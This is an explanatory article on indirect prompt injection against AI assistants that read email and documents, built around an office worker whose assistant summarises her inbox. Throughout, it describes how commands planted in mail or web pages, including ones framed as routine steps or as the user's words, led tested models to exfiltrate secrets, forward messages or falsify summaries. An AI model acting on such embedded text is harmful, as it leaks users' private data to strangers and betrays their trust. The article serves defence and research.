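# Hidden commands in email and documents: how AI assistants that read and summarise can be made to leak data

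## How an assistant comes to read text written by strangers

AI mail assistants use a language model, an AI system that generates text in response to text, to search, summarise and answer a person's email. Large software companies now build them into products people already use for work. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office programs. In January 2026, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced a feature that uses the contents of a user's inbox to answer questions. About 3 billion people use Gmail.

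These assistants are vulnerable because anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and the assistant processes that mail together with the owner's private messages. A stranger can therefore send a message telling the assistant to find private information and pass it on. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Whether it works depends on the model, the software around it, and what that software allows the assistant to do.

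### One request, from question to summary

An office worker asks her assistant to summarise the day's mail. Her inbox holds three new messages. The first is a supplier's invoice, with an amount due and an account number. In the second, her manager asks her to send the budget to finance. The third is from a stranger. Most of it looks like a routine business enquiry, but one passage contains instructions for any AI assistant that processes the message to find confidential material in the mailbox and get it to the sender.

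That passage is an embedded command, which is text that someone puts in a message or document to make the agent reading it act for them. An agent, or assistant, is a language model that uses connected data and tools to carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, prefers "assistant" and notes that "agent" sometimes refers to more autonomous deployments.

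The model works only from its context, which is all the text available to it when it answers. When the office worker presses enter, the context typically holds the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and her one-sentence request. It does not yet include her mail, which software has to fetch.

Microsoft says that Copilot searches the user's data before sending a request to the model. It searches through Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to mail, chats and documents, and adds text from what it finds to the request. Microsoft calls this step "grounding". After the model answers, Copilot may search again. According to a Microsoft training page, it also runs security, compliance and privacy checks and generates any commands for the app before showing the user the result.

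Other assistants leave the search to the model. In the design that OpenAI documents, the model generates a message, known as a tool call, addressed to a tool such as a program that searches the mailbox. The software runs the search, adds the result to the conversation as a new message, and runs the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn. A request for a summary can therefore lead to several tool calls, one to list the day's messages and others to open them, and the context grows each time.

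Either way, the invoice, the manager's note and the stranger's message end up in the context beside the office worker's request. She did nothing careless. She did not open the stranger's message or choose to include it, but her request for "the day's mail" covered everything that arrived.

If all goes well, the model then writes a few lines reporting that an invoice is due, the manager wants the budget sent to finance, and a stranger has made an enquiry. If the model instead treats the embedded command as part of its task, its next output may be a tool call that the user never asked for. Assistants can already take a wide range of actions. According to a Microsoft support page, Copilot in Outlook can archive, delete and move messages and create inbox rules on request. In March 2026 Microsoft began to roll out a version of Copilot Chat that can draft and send an email at the user's request,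 with a final review before it is sent. OpenAI asks its models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and gives sending an email as an example.

### Who wrote what

Software gives the model some information about where text came from by labelling each message in a conversation with a role. OpenAI's format has five roles: "system" for OpenAI's own messages, "developer" for the maker of the application, "user" for the person using it, "assistant" for the model's earlier output, and "tool" for whatever a program returns. The application sets these labels, and the model cannot change them.

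Under OpenAI's scheme, a text's role determines how much authority its author has to direct the assistant. A developer's instructions outrank a user's. Tool results have no authority by default, so the assistant should treat any instructions inside them as information. It may therefore report that the stranger's message contains directions for AI systems, but it should not carry them out.

Relying on this rule has two problems. The first is that the rule describes what OpenAI wants from its models, and the company acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document. Models can break the rule because instructions and data reach them as a single run of text. The second is that a role records the channel through which text arrived and identifies the author only roughly. When a search tool returns the day's mail, messages from the manager, the supplier and the stranger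 all get the "tool" role, and the senders' names appear only as more text in the result. The "user" role has a similar limit. OpenAI describes it as partly a catch-all for data that a developer wants to give the model, and warns that users sometimes include outside text in their own messages without marking where it begins and ends.

Access permissions do not keep the stranger's message from the assistant. Copilot can reach only the data that the signed-in user has permission to open, which stops the office worker from reading her colleagues' private files through it. But the stranger's message is in her own inbox, and she has permission to read it, so Copilot can read it too, just as it can read the invoice. Permissions do limit the loss, because an embedded command can expose at most what the office worker herself could open.

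### Indirect prompt injection and its relatives

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker embeds a command in content that the model reads for an honest user. Government bodies describe the attack similarly. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, stresses in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the attacker has no direct access to the AI system, and gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's screening tool will approve it. In the United States, NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* calls the attack "agent hijacking" when the planted text causes an agent to take harmful actions, and lists emails, files and websites as places where the text may be planted.

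A more recent definition, in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes embedded instructions that influence an agent "beyond the authority granted to that content". This wording suits email particularly well, because the office worker wants her messages to influence the summary. The stranger can fairly expect the summary to mention the enquiry, but sending it gives no right to search her mailbox.

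The software developer Simon Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which text that an attacker enters on a web page runs as a command to the site's database. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the early cases the attacker was the user, who typed text into a chatbot to override its instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. One poisoned document can affect every user whose assistant retrieves it.

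Many people still confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into producing output that its maker has trained it to refuse. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing tend to treat it as the model vendor's problem. A company that connects an assistant to its staff's email cannot take that view, because its own employees stand to lose data.

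OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares prompt injections, which try to trick AI systems into doing something their users did not ask for, to phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away sensitive information. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an agent to answer her overnight email, and one of the messages misleads the agent into finding her bank statements and sharing them with the sender.

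A phishing email must persuade the office worker, who may well notice that she has never heard of the sender. An embedded command only has to work on the software, and she may never open the message that contains it, so teaching staff to recognise suspicious mail is of limited help. The two attacks have nevertheless grown more alike in style. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through pretence and misplaced trust. Earlier ones relied more on blunt orders to the model.

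### The 2023 demonstrations

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea that a stranger could attack an assistant through the text it reads, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They observed that researchers had until then assumed the attacker was the person typing the prompt. They coined the term "indirect prompt injection" and named personal assistants and email programs among the likely targets.

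To test the idea, the researchers built a mock assistant on the OpenAI models of the time. It could search the web, read and send email, consult an address book and store notes. Every tool returned content the researchers had prepared, and the assistant could not contact any real system. In the email demonstration, the assistant processed an incoming message with an embedded command, searched the address book and forwarded the message to others, whose own assistants might then process it. The researchers also tried the approach on a live product, Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. They made the chatbot get a user to reveal their name and present a link that would send the name to an attacker.

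Greshake and colleagues showed that the attacks could succeed in individual cases but did not measure how often they worked, and newer models have long since replaced the ones they used. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how easily a current assistant could be manipulated. The arrangement they described is more relevant now, because assistants that read mail, look things up and send replies were still hypothetical products when they built their mock version and are now ordinary commercial ones.

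They also observed that in early 2023 Bing Chat ended a session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but followed similar text when it arrived inside a web page. The safeguard covered only what the user typed, so it did not stop indirect attacks, in which someone else writes the malicious text.

### Three conditions for a leak

An embedded command in the context is not yet a leak, which is a flow of information to someone whom the user did not mean to have it. Willison's account of what else has to be in place has become a common reference point. He names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination, and calls them the "lethal trifecta":

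- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Having all three makes a leak possible, but its likelihood depends on how likely the model is to follow the hidden command. Willison thought in 2025 that there was "a very good chance" it would, though he noted that models do not behave the same way every time.

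OpenAI uses a similar two-part test. An attacker needs a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The source corresponds to untrusted content on Willison's list. The sink is broader than the list's external communication item because it can include any harmful use of a tool, such as deleting files. For data theft, Willison's list is more useful because it makes private data a separate item that a designer could remove.

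A mail assistant has access to private data by design. Copilot can draw on a user's emails, files, chats and meetings, and Microsoft states that this access is on by default for people with the relevant licence. The office worker could switch it off, but Copilot would then answer without consulting her mailbox and could not summarise the day's mail.

An assistant that reads email is also exposed to untrusted content, because inboxes receive messages from people their owners do not know. Willison calls a tool that can access email "a perfect source of untrusted content", since an attacker can write to it. The supplier was once a stranger too, and an assistant that ignored all unfamiliar senders would shut out new customers along with attackers. The office worker also cannot easily separate the untrusted text from the private data, because both sit in the same mailbox and a single search returns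 them together.

The remaining condition is a way to send data out, which varies much more from one product to another. Email is the obvious route, but Willison points out that loading an image from the web, or showing a link for the user to click, can also carry information to an attacker. Suppose the office worker's assistant had no such route and could only display plain text on her screen. The stranger's command could still spoil the summary by making the assistant leave out the manager's request or misstate the account number on the invoice. Greshake and colleagues warned of manipulated email summaries of this kind. Such errors would do harm, and the wrong account number could be expensive, but the budget would stay in her mailbox.

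## Why text inside a message can be taken as a command

Even when all three conditions for a leak are met, data leaks only if the model acts on what the stranger wrote. That depends on whether the model distinguishes a request addressed to it from one in the text it is reading, a distinction people make without much thought.

### Instruction, data and authority

An instruction is text that asks for something. Data is text to work on, for example by summarising, translating or filing it. Authority is an author's right to direct what the agent does. A reader can usually spot an instruction from its wording alone, but whether the text is also data, and whether its author has authority, depends on who wrote it, who is reading it and what the reader is trying to do.

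One sentence in the manager's email asks the office worker to send the budget to finance. To her, this is an instruction from someone entitled to give it, but to the assistant summarising her mail, it is data. The assistant should report that the manager wants the budget sent. It should not send the budget itself, even though the request is genuine, because the manager has authority over the office worker but not over her assistant.

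If she reads the summary and tells the assistant to do what her manager asks, it should then find the budget and prepare a message to finance. The sentence in the email hasn't changed, but she has now authorised that one task.

Telling the assistant to ignore all instructions in mail therefore does not solve the problem. Much of work email consists of people asking each other for things, and an assistant that followed this rule literally would leave the manager's request out of the summary, where it is probably the most useful line. A narrower rule that let the assistant report requests but never act on them would keep the request in the summary, but it would also block the follow-up that the office worker asked for.

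Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, give the starker example of an email that requests the deletion of a database when the user only wants a summary. They argue that whether an agent carries out a command should depend on the command's role in the task, and that the wording alone cannot settle this. In their experiments, they gave a model the same harmless calculation twice, once as a request to carry out and once as a note to summarise. The model should do the calculation in the first case and only summarise the note in the second, even though the calculation is worded identically.

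The stranger's passage may therefore look much like the manager's sentence, but it lacks the manager's authority. Wang and colleagues state that permission to publish content an agent will read does not bring authority to direct the agent.

### How labels are meant to carry authority

Wording cannot show who has authority, so the software has to supply that information, mainly through role labels. OpenAI calls its ranking of sources the "chain of command". The first version of the company's rules, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, treated tool results, file attachments and quoted text in any message as untrusted data. If the office worker pastes the stranger's email into the chat inside quotation marks, the email should by default have no more authority than if the assistant had fetched it.

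To apply the ranking, the model has to track which label covers which text. This is easy in principle. Chat software separates messages with special markers that cannot occur inside a message's own text, and normally puts the role straight after the marker. A model could find the source of any sentence by looking back to the last genuine marker. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that even a two-layer network could do this.

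Training does not necessarily teach a model that rule, however. In ordinary conversations, text labelled "user" reads like a person asking for something, and text labelled "tool" reads like search results or records. A model can therefore identify the source correctly almost every time by using either the label or the wording. The two methods give different results only when the wording doesn't match the label, as in an email with an embedded command, which is labelled "tool" but worded like a user's request.

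### The role confusion study

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated what models do in that case. A model that obeys a planted command may have mistaken its source, or it may have tracked the source correctly and obeyed anyway. Behaviour alone doesn't show which happened, so the researchers looked at the model's internal states.

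As a model processes text, it converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, which it revises from layer to layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from those numbers, in this case the role of the text. Ye and colleagues trained probes on 250 passages of ordinary web text, placing each passage under five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool, and the model's own reasoning. This gave about 1,250 training sequences per model. Because the words were identical under every label, only the label could account for a difference in the numbers. A probe trained on real conversations might instead have learned what users and tools tend to sound like. The researchers also left out the numbers for the label tokens themselves, so the probe had to learn how a label affects the text that follows it.

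For each token, a probe gives the probability of each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and the probability of the tool role "Toolness".

The researchers first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, a model whose internals OpenAI has made public. With the correct labels in place, the assistant's replies scored 96% on average for the assistant role. When the researchers deleted every label, the replies still scored 92%, even though the probes had been trained only on the effect of labels. They then put the whole conversation under a single "user" label, and the replies again scored 92% for the assistant role and only 1% for the user role. The style of the text produced the same signal inside the model as a label would, and it had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

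A larger test came closer to the office worker's situation. The researchers took 200 real conversations and relabelled the users' messages as tool output, which is the label that a stranger's request gets when it turns up in a mailbox search. If labels decided the matter, Userness should have dropped to about zero. Ye and colleagues measured the following averages in four open models:

| Model | Userness under the "user" label | Userness under the "tool" label | Toolness under the "tool" label |
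|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The label lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The researchers also found that models can mistake outside text for their own reasoning and then act on it with little scrutiny.

### A thousand attempts to steal a file

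To test whether the probe readings were connected with what the model does, Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent built on gpt-oss-20b to send out a file of simulated passwords. The agent was asked to summarise a web page that contained a planted command. They kept the command the same and varied the text around it, using 212 framings. Some presented the command as the user's words, some as a tool's, and some did not attribute it to anyone. The researchers measured the Userness of the command alone, not the framing, before the model generated any response.

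The researchers then grouped the attempts by Userness. The success rate rose fairly steadily from 2% in the lowest group to 70% in the highest. Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness, so a claim about who was speaking could shift the model's internal state in much the same direction as a real label. Higher Userness still went with more success when the researchers controlled for the claimed source, which suggests that the link isn't only due to posing as the user being an effective tactic.

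The 70% comes from one fairly small, susceptible model, so it is not an estimate for mail assistants in general. In a separate test with 100 ordinary planted commands, gpt-oss-20b sent out the file 26% of the time, while the other OpenAI models tested did so 0% to 2% of the time.

Among those sturdier models, the researchers could probe only gpt-oss-120b. A probe needs access to a model's internal states, and the other models are closed, so only their makers have that access. Under the "tool" label, gpt-oss-120b's Userness was almost as high as that of gpt-oss-20b, which suggests that the larger model's resistance did not come from better tracking of sources. The probe results cover four open models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). A company that rents a closed model over the internet could not run the same check on its own mail assistant.

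### Does confusion cause the obedience?

The probe's reading can predict whether an attack will succeed without measuring what makes it succeed. Owain Mogford, who tests AI systems for weaknesses professionally, asked whether the probe was "a lever or a thermometer". If it is a thermometer, changing its reading would not stop the attack.

Mogford rebuilt the study's main experiments on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then tried to establish the cause by changing the model's internal state without changing the text. His tests used the forged-reasoning attacks and only 16 prompts.

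Two of Mogford's tests failed to show whether the signal the probe picks up helps cause an attack to succeed or only accompanies success. In one, he pushed the model's internal state along the direction the probe had identified, and the success rate hardly changed. It also hardly changed when he used a direction built specifically to change whether the model complied, so the method was too weak to show anything. In the other test, he replaced the internal state of a successful attack with that of a reworded version that tended to fail. Success fell from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size lowered it as much. Mogford thought some of his other results leaned towards the signal only accompanying success, but he drew no conclusion.

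One of the paper's authors replied under his post and agreed that the probes take a measurement and do not locate the cause. The author based the causal claim on the design of the 1,000 attempts, which kept the command fixed and varied only its framing, so the content of the command cannot explain the difference. The probe reading came before the model complied, so compliance cannot have caused it. Any hidden third factor would have to respond to both real labels and false claims about the source, and also affect compliance, which would make it hard to distinguish from the role itself.

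This argument by elimination is reasonable, and keeping the command fixed makes it much stronger than a correlation alone. But it doesn't show which part of "being the user's text" matters. For instance, a user's message is also what the model is about to answer, so a framing might make a command more prominent as something to answer without changing much else. The author would probably count that as part of the role.

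Yu and colleagues trained probes on smaller open models to tell whether a piece of text was an instruction to carry out or data to work on, while controlling for quotation marks and other formatting. On their strictest test the probes scored about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the models evidently held information about the distinction. In a simple choice between two tools, changing a model's internal state along the direction that marked this distinction, at the right depth in the network, also switched its choice in 82% to 98% of cases.

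Yu and colleagues got a different result when they tested attacks in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated agent tasks for testing prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time in its workplace-chat tasks, and editing the model along the instruction-or-data direction barely changed that rate. Editing along a direction derived from comparing successful and failed attacks lowered it to 21.2%. A probe can therefore detect a distinction inside a model even if editing along that distinction does not reliably control what the model does. This does not refute Ye and colleagues, because their probes tracked labels, while the main probes of Yu and colleagues tracked how the user's request framed the text. But it is evidence against treating any single probe reading as the mechanism by which a model takes text as a command.

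### Knowing the source or remembering the attack

Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model may ignore a stranger's command. In "role perception", the model has tracked that the text came from a tool and so has no authority. In "attack memorization", the text resembles attacks the model saw in training, such as requests to send a password file to an unknown address. They take the distinction from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who asked in *The Illusion of Role Separation* whether training teaches models to tell roles apart or only to memorise known triggers.

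A model may resist hidden commands because it tracks where text comes from or because it remembers similar attacks from training. New attacks can show which, whereas a model would ignore familiar ones in either case. A model that tracks sources should resist newly worded commands just as well, because they still arrive in a tool result. If it relies on memory, its resistance should weaken as attacks become less like those in its training.

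The two approaches also lead to different mistakes with honest requests. Suppose the office worker wants the budget sent to an outside accountant. A model that tracks sources can accept the request because it came from her. A model that relies on learned patterns of theft has to treat her request as suspicious too. Ye and colleagues object that the second approach shifts control from the user to the model's own judgement of what to allow.

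The researchers conclude that current defences rely on memory. They cite their probe results and the success of skilled human attackers against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the probes covered four models and persistent attackers would probably also beat a model that tracked sources imperfectly.

Training experiments give more direct evidence, because the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. Wang, Jiang and colleagues found that models trained to separate system text from user text often relied on two shortcuts: the type of task in the text and how close the text was to the beginning. More varied training data weakened the shortcuts, but the researchers describe this as repeated patching rather than a deeper fix. Ye and colleagues later found the second shortcut in gpt-oss-20b, where text near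 the start registered as system instructions whatever its label.

Edelman and colleagues trained two versions of a newer open model, Qwen3.5-27B, one on outside text that imitated the content of another role's messages and the other on outside text that imitated the formatting around them. Each version did very well on unfamiliar examples of the kind it was trained on. But training on imitated formatting gave no protection against imitated content, and training on imitated content gave very little against imitated formatting. Neither version had learned the simple rule of looking back to the last genuine marker, which would have defeated both kinds of imitation.

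The same researchers found the weakness in recent commercial models. They compared how often a model carried out an AgentDojo office task when the request came from the user and when it came from planted text disguised as the user's. GPT-5.4 complied with 49.8% of the user's requests and 47.8% of the planted ones. Claude Opus 5 complied with 28.6% and 29.7%. Both models refused many of the tasks, some of which were plainly harmful, but whether the user had made the request made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished between the two somewhat, complying with 65.5% of the user's requests and 43.2% of the planted ones.

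These tests gave the attacker more freedom than many products would. The researchers allowed any text in the tool results, whereas a mail system can remove or alter suspicious formatting before the model receives it. The figures describe the models, not the products built on them, and cover only attacks that impersonate the user.

### Commands that look like part of the job

An embedded command can be written to look like an ordinary step in the task rather than a message from the user. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) tested such commands on an agent that had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret. A written policy forbade the agent from sending the secret anywhere except one trusted address. The agent's tools only recorded what it tried to do, so nothing could leak. Rahman and Kim ran each test once with a clean page and once with a page containing the command. They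 counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept the secret when given the clean page and tried to give it away when given the other.

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, resisted all 200 attempts using ten kinds of openly worded attack. Eight other versions of the request made the same leak look like routine data handling or made the destination look approved. With these, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 64 of 160 attempts, or 40%. Some versions never worked on it and others worked every time. Four of the other five models showed a similar jump. The exception, Mistral 7B, leaked at about the same rate either way, 26% and 27.5%.

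Small changes of wording had a large effect. When Rahman and Kim paraphrased one of the successful framings, the paraphrases' success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They calculated that an attacker who tried three of those paraphrases would succeed about 96% of the time. A security test with one fixed wording can therefore greatly overstate or understate the risk. Framings that looked routine did not always succeed. Thirteen framings that the researchers wrote from scratch failed in all 130 attempts, including several they had expected to work.

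Rahman and Kim tested whether the routine framings were overcoming a refusal or whether the model had never seen them as something to refuse. They deleted the confidentiality policy and ran the attacks again. If GPT-4o had been ignoring the openly worded commands because of the policy, those commands should now have succeeded, but it still ignored every one. The success rate of the routine framings rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a smaller change than the researchers had seen between two runs of an identical test. They concluded that the model was confusing instructions with data, and that it carried out the routine commands because it took them as part of its task, while ignoring the open ones as unrelated.

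The test supports that reading but does not fully separate confusion from a failure of safety training, because deleting a policy from the model's instructions does not change its training. GPT-4o may have ignored the open commands because it had been trained to recognise that kind of attack. If so, the routine framings worked because they fell outside what it had learned. That would also be a failure of training, and it is what Ye and colleagues' account of memory predicts.

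The wording of the policy also mattered. A version that banned sending the secret "in any form" stopped all 120 attempts with the routine framings. When the researchers removed that phrase and kept a list of specific forbidden actions, the success rate went back up to 48.8%. GPT-4o followed a confidentiality rule that plainly covered the case, but often did not extend a narrower rule to cover it.

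All six models were small or are now old, and the agent made only one decision per test, whereas a real assistant might take many steps. Rahman and Kim also tried a few of the framings on the ChatGPT product, using their own account and a made-up secret, and it did not reveal the secret in any of the 48 valid attempts. They could not tell whether this was due to a different model, a filter or something else in the product.

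Their results nevertheless suggest a problem that better source tracking might not solve. Suppose the office worker asks her assistant to pay the supplier, and the invoice asks customers to quote the invoice number with their payment. The assistant should include the number, because although the supplier has no authority over it, the sentence explains how to do what she asked. A planted command can take the same form but ask for something confidential instead. Both sentences arrive in a tool result from someone outside the company, so even a model that identified their sources perfectly would still have to work out which one served her request.

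## When passing on information is the job: telling a summary from a leak

An honest email to the supplier and a theft of confidential data can look very similar, which might suggest that these agents leak because leaking is part of their normal function. On that view, their job is already to find things in private mail and pass them on, and an embedded command only changes the address.

That conclusion treats two kinds of disclosure as one. Telling the office worker what is in her mailbox is the assistant's job, while telling an outsider is a leak. The two can look alike until the last step, when the assistant sends the result. To summarise the manager's message, the assistant finds it, extracts the request, restates it and sends the result to the office worker's screen. To leak the budget, it does the same with the figures in the file but sends them to the stranger.

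In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent built on a small open model contacted an attacker's address in 88% to 89% of runs when the web page it fetched contained an embedded command. It never did so in 120 control runs with clean pages, so sending data to a stranger was not part of its normal work. But the control runs tested only whether the agent contacted the attacker's address, so they could not show whether it would share too much with a legitimate contact.

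Some agents disclose more than a task requires even without an embedded command. In one test in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), other agents asked a professor's calendar agent when the professor was free. It gave the free times, but in every run it also named the events on the calendar. The questions were part of an attempt to piece together the professor's week, though each was an ordinary question about availability.

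An assistant that finds the data an attacker wants may still not send it out. *IterInject* (2026) tested four models. One extracted the data in 75.0% of attempts but sent it in only 44.5%, while the gap for the other three was about 10 percentage points or less.

### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity is a theory for deciding when passing on information is acceptable. Nissenbaum (2004) developed it in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* to explain what is wrong with surveillance in public places, where nothing is secret in the usual sense. According to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, it has become a dominant theory of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science.

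The theory defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, so a flow is not in itself a harm. A tenant who gives a landlord details of her finances loses no privacy if landlords normally receive such details. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the "transmission principle". The transmission principle is the condition under which the information is shared, such as in confidence, with the subject's consent, or because the law requires it. A flow is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting on all five parameters.

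Suppose the budget in the office worker's mailbox lists what each member of her team earns. The assistant could pass the salaries on in three ways:

| | Summary for the office worker | Copy for finance, at her request | Copy for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | The assistant, for her | The assistant, for her | The assistant, in her name |
| Recipient | The office worker | The finance department | The stranger |
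| Subject | Her team | Her team | Her team |
| Information | Salaries | Salaries | Salaries |
| Transmission principle | She may read her own mail | In confidence, for finance's work | None that anyone with authority has approved |

The information is the same in every column, so labelling salaries "sensitive" would not separate these cases. Nissenbaum objects to judging privacy by any single factor, including a person's control over data about them. She now thinks her theory may need another parameter, for how data is used, because a recipient can obtain data properly and then use it for something else.

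The theory covers more cases than a definition of a leak based on what the user meant. If the office worker told her assistant to post the salaries on a public web page, the assistant would be doing what she wanted, but her colleagues could still object. Nissenbaum also allows existing norms to be questioned. She counts a breach against a new practice at first, then weighs the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. This matters for mail assistants because people have had little time to settle what an assistant may do with a message that a colleague meant for one reader.

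### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* illustrates an older idea in computer security, about permissions, with a story from a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, could write diagnostic output to a file that the user named. The compiler also had permission to write to its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A user who didn't have permission to change the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler, which did have permission, overwrote the billing records.

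Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler "serv[ing] two masters", the user and the company, with no way to specify whose authority it is using for each file. His remedy is a capability, a token that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for his own output file, and the compiler uses that capability to write his output. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot get the compiler to overwrite it.

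The stranger's attack works in a similar way. He cannot search the office worker's mailbox, but her assistant can, and he tries to make it use her rights for him. The comparison is imperfect, because Hardy's compiler had two genuine sources of authority, while the stranger supplies none. Hardy's remedy also relied on the compiler's code fixing the purpose of every write. A language model's purposes depend on how it interprets text, some of which the stranger wrote. David C therefore calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that developers can fix the classic fault but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of this one.

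*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly. In this definition, the attack comes from the agent's own user, who asks for something she has no right to see, such as every employee's salary, and the agent fetches it with its own wider permissions. The paper classes a stranger's attack separately, as indirect prompt injection. The distinction matters for a product like Copilot, whose permission limits stop the salary request but not the stranger's attack.

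### Hard cases

Suppose the office worker asks her assistant to send a digest of the week's mail to her team's mailing list. The summary it would have shown her includes the salaries, and the list includes a contractor. She did not mean to show her teammates each other's pay. Under contextual integrity, the problem is that the recipients have changed. The confused deputy problem doesn't cover this case, because nobody has tricked the assistant. *Capable but Careless* (2026) includes instructions for this kind of case, which tell an agent to establish exactly who will read its output before it writes. The instructions note that everyone invited to a calendar event can see its description, including people outside the company.

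Next, suppose the supplier asks when payment will arrive. The assistant automatically replies with the date and quotes the earlier thread, in which the office worker and her manager discussed finding a cheaper supplier. The supplier is entitled to the date but not to the thread. This is a leak even if the question was innocent and there was no attack. If the supplier worded the question to draw out the thread, the assistant is also a confused deputy. The outgoing email is the same in both cases, so checking outgoing mail could catch either leak, while searching incoming mail for malicious text could catch only the deliberate one.

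A request to forward a tax file to a new accountant is harder. The office worker makes the request herself, but the accountant's address is in a message that arrived this morning. Sending the file to the accountant is appropriate, and she has authorized it, but neither fact shows whether the accountant or an impostor wrote the message. If an impostor wrote it, the assistant would leak the file by using that address, even though the message supplied nothing else.

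An agent can check a request against other information. In the email tests in *ClawSafety* (2026), the agent compared a claimed change with other files it could read, and it rejected requests from unknown addresses however the sender framed them. Requests for data succeeded most often when they appeared to come from a team lead or manager. Comparing records would help with the supplier, whose account number is on old invoices. It wouldn't help with a new accountant, who has no old invoices to check, and a rule against unknown addresses would block the real accountant as well as an impostor.

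The last case is the falsified summary, which gives the wrong account number for the supplier. The office worker receives a summary of her own mail, so the flow looks appropriate on all five parameters, but the content is false. The confused deputy fits this case better, because the stranger has exploited the trust that the office worker places in her assistant. The defence in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is explicitly not meant to stop attacks that only alter text. A company that monitors only outgoing data would also miss this attack, at least until the office worker paid the wrong account.

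### Attacks that need an extra tool and attacks that do not

He and colleagues also sort attacks by whether the attacker's goal requires a tool that the user's task does not. Summarising the day's mail takes a search tool and a reading tool. The stranger also needs the assistant to use the sending tool to email the budget out, which the summary does not require. Software can detect that extra tool use without interpreting the message.

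When the office worker asks the assistant to answer the supplier, sending a message becomes part of the job. An embedded command then only needs to add a recipient or change what the reply contains, and the assistant uses only the tools anyone would expect. Such attacks are harder to stop in general, according to He and colleagues, because restricting the available tools does nothing against them.

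Siu and colleagues say that an indirect prompt injection has occurred when an instruction from an unauthorised source causes an action that does not serve the user's task. This definition works for ordinary outside instructions, such as a recipe's baking temperature, which comes from a stranger but serves a user who asked for the dish. It works less well for their other example, in which a recipe site tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues count this as a violation because only the user may choose how to pay. But buying the ingredients serves the user's task, so their formal definition would allow the purchase. Checking whether the action as a whole serves the user is not enough, because an attacker may have changed only one detail. The recipient, the attachment and the payment method each need a separate check.

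AttriGuard, a system built by He and colleagues, instead checks what caused the action. It repeats the agent's last step after weakening anything in the outside text that reads like a command. If the tool call disappears or changes substantially, the outside text probably caused it, and the system blocks the call. In their tests, it stopped every fixed attack, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

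This approach has a limit that no refinement would remove. If a user says "Complete the to-do list in this file", the outside text is supposed to determine what the agent does, so its influence is not evidence of an attack, even if an attacker can edit the file. He et al. also exclude such cases.

### Personal data in a simulated bank

Embedded commands might work best when the user's honest task already involves many of the same steps as a theft. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this. The study used a simulated banking agent. The user asked for an ordinary service, while an embedded command told the agent to email out personal data it had seen during the task.

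The researchers began with the 16 banking tasks in AgentDojo and six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-4. They tried four commands that asked for different combinations of a password and other details. The attacks succeeded around 20% of the time on average, and 40% of the time against Llama-4.

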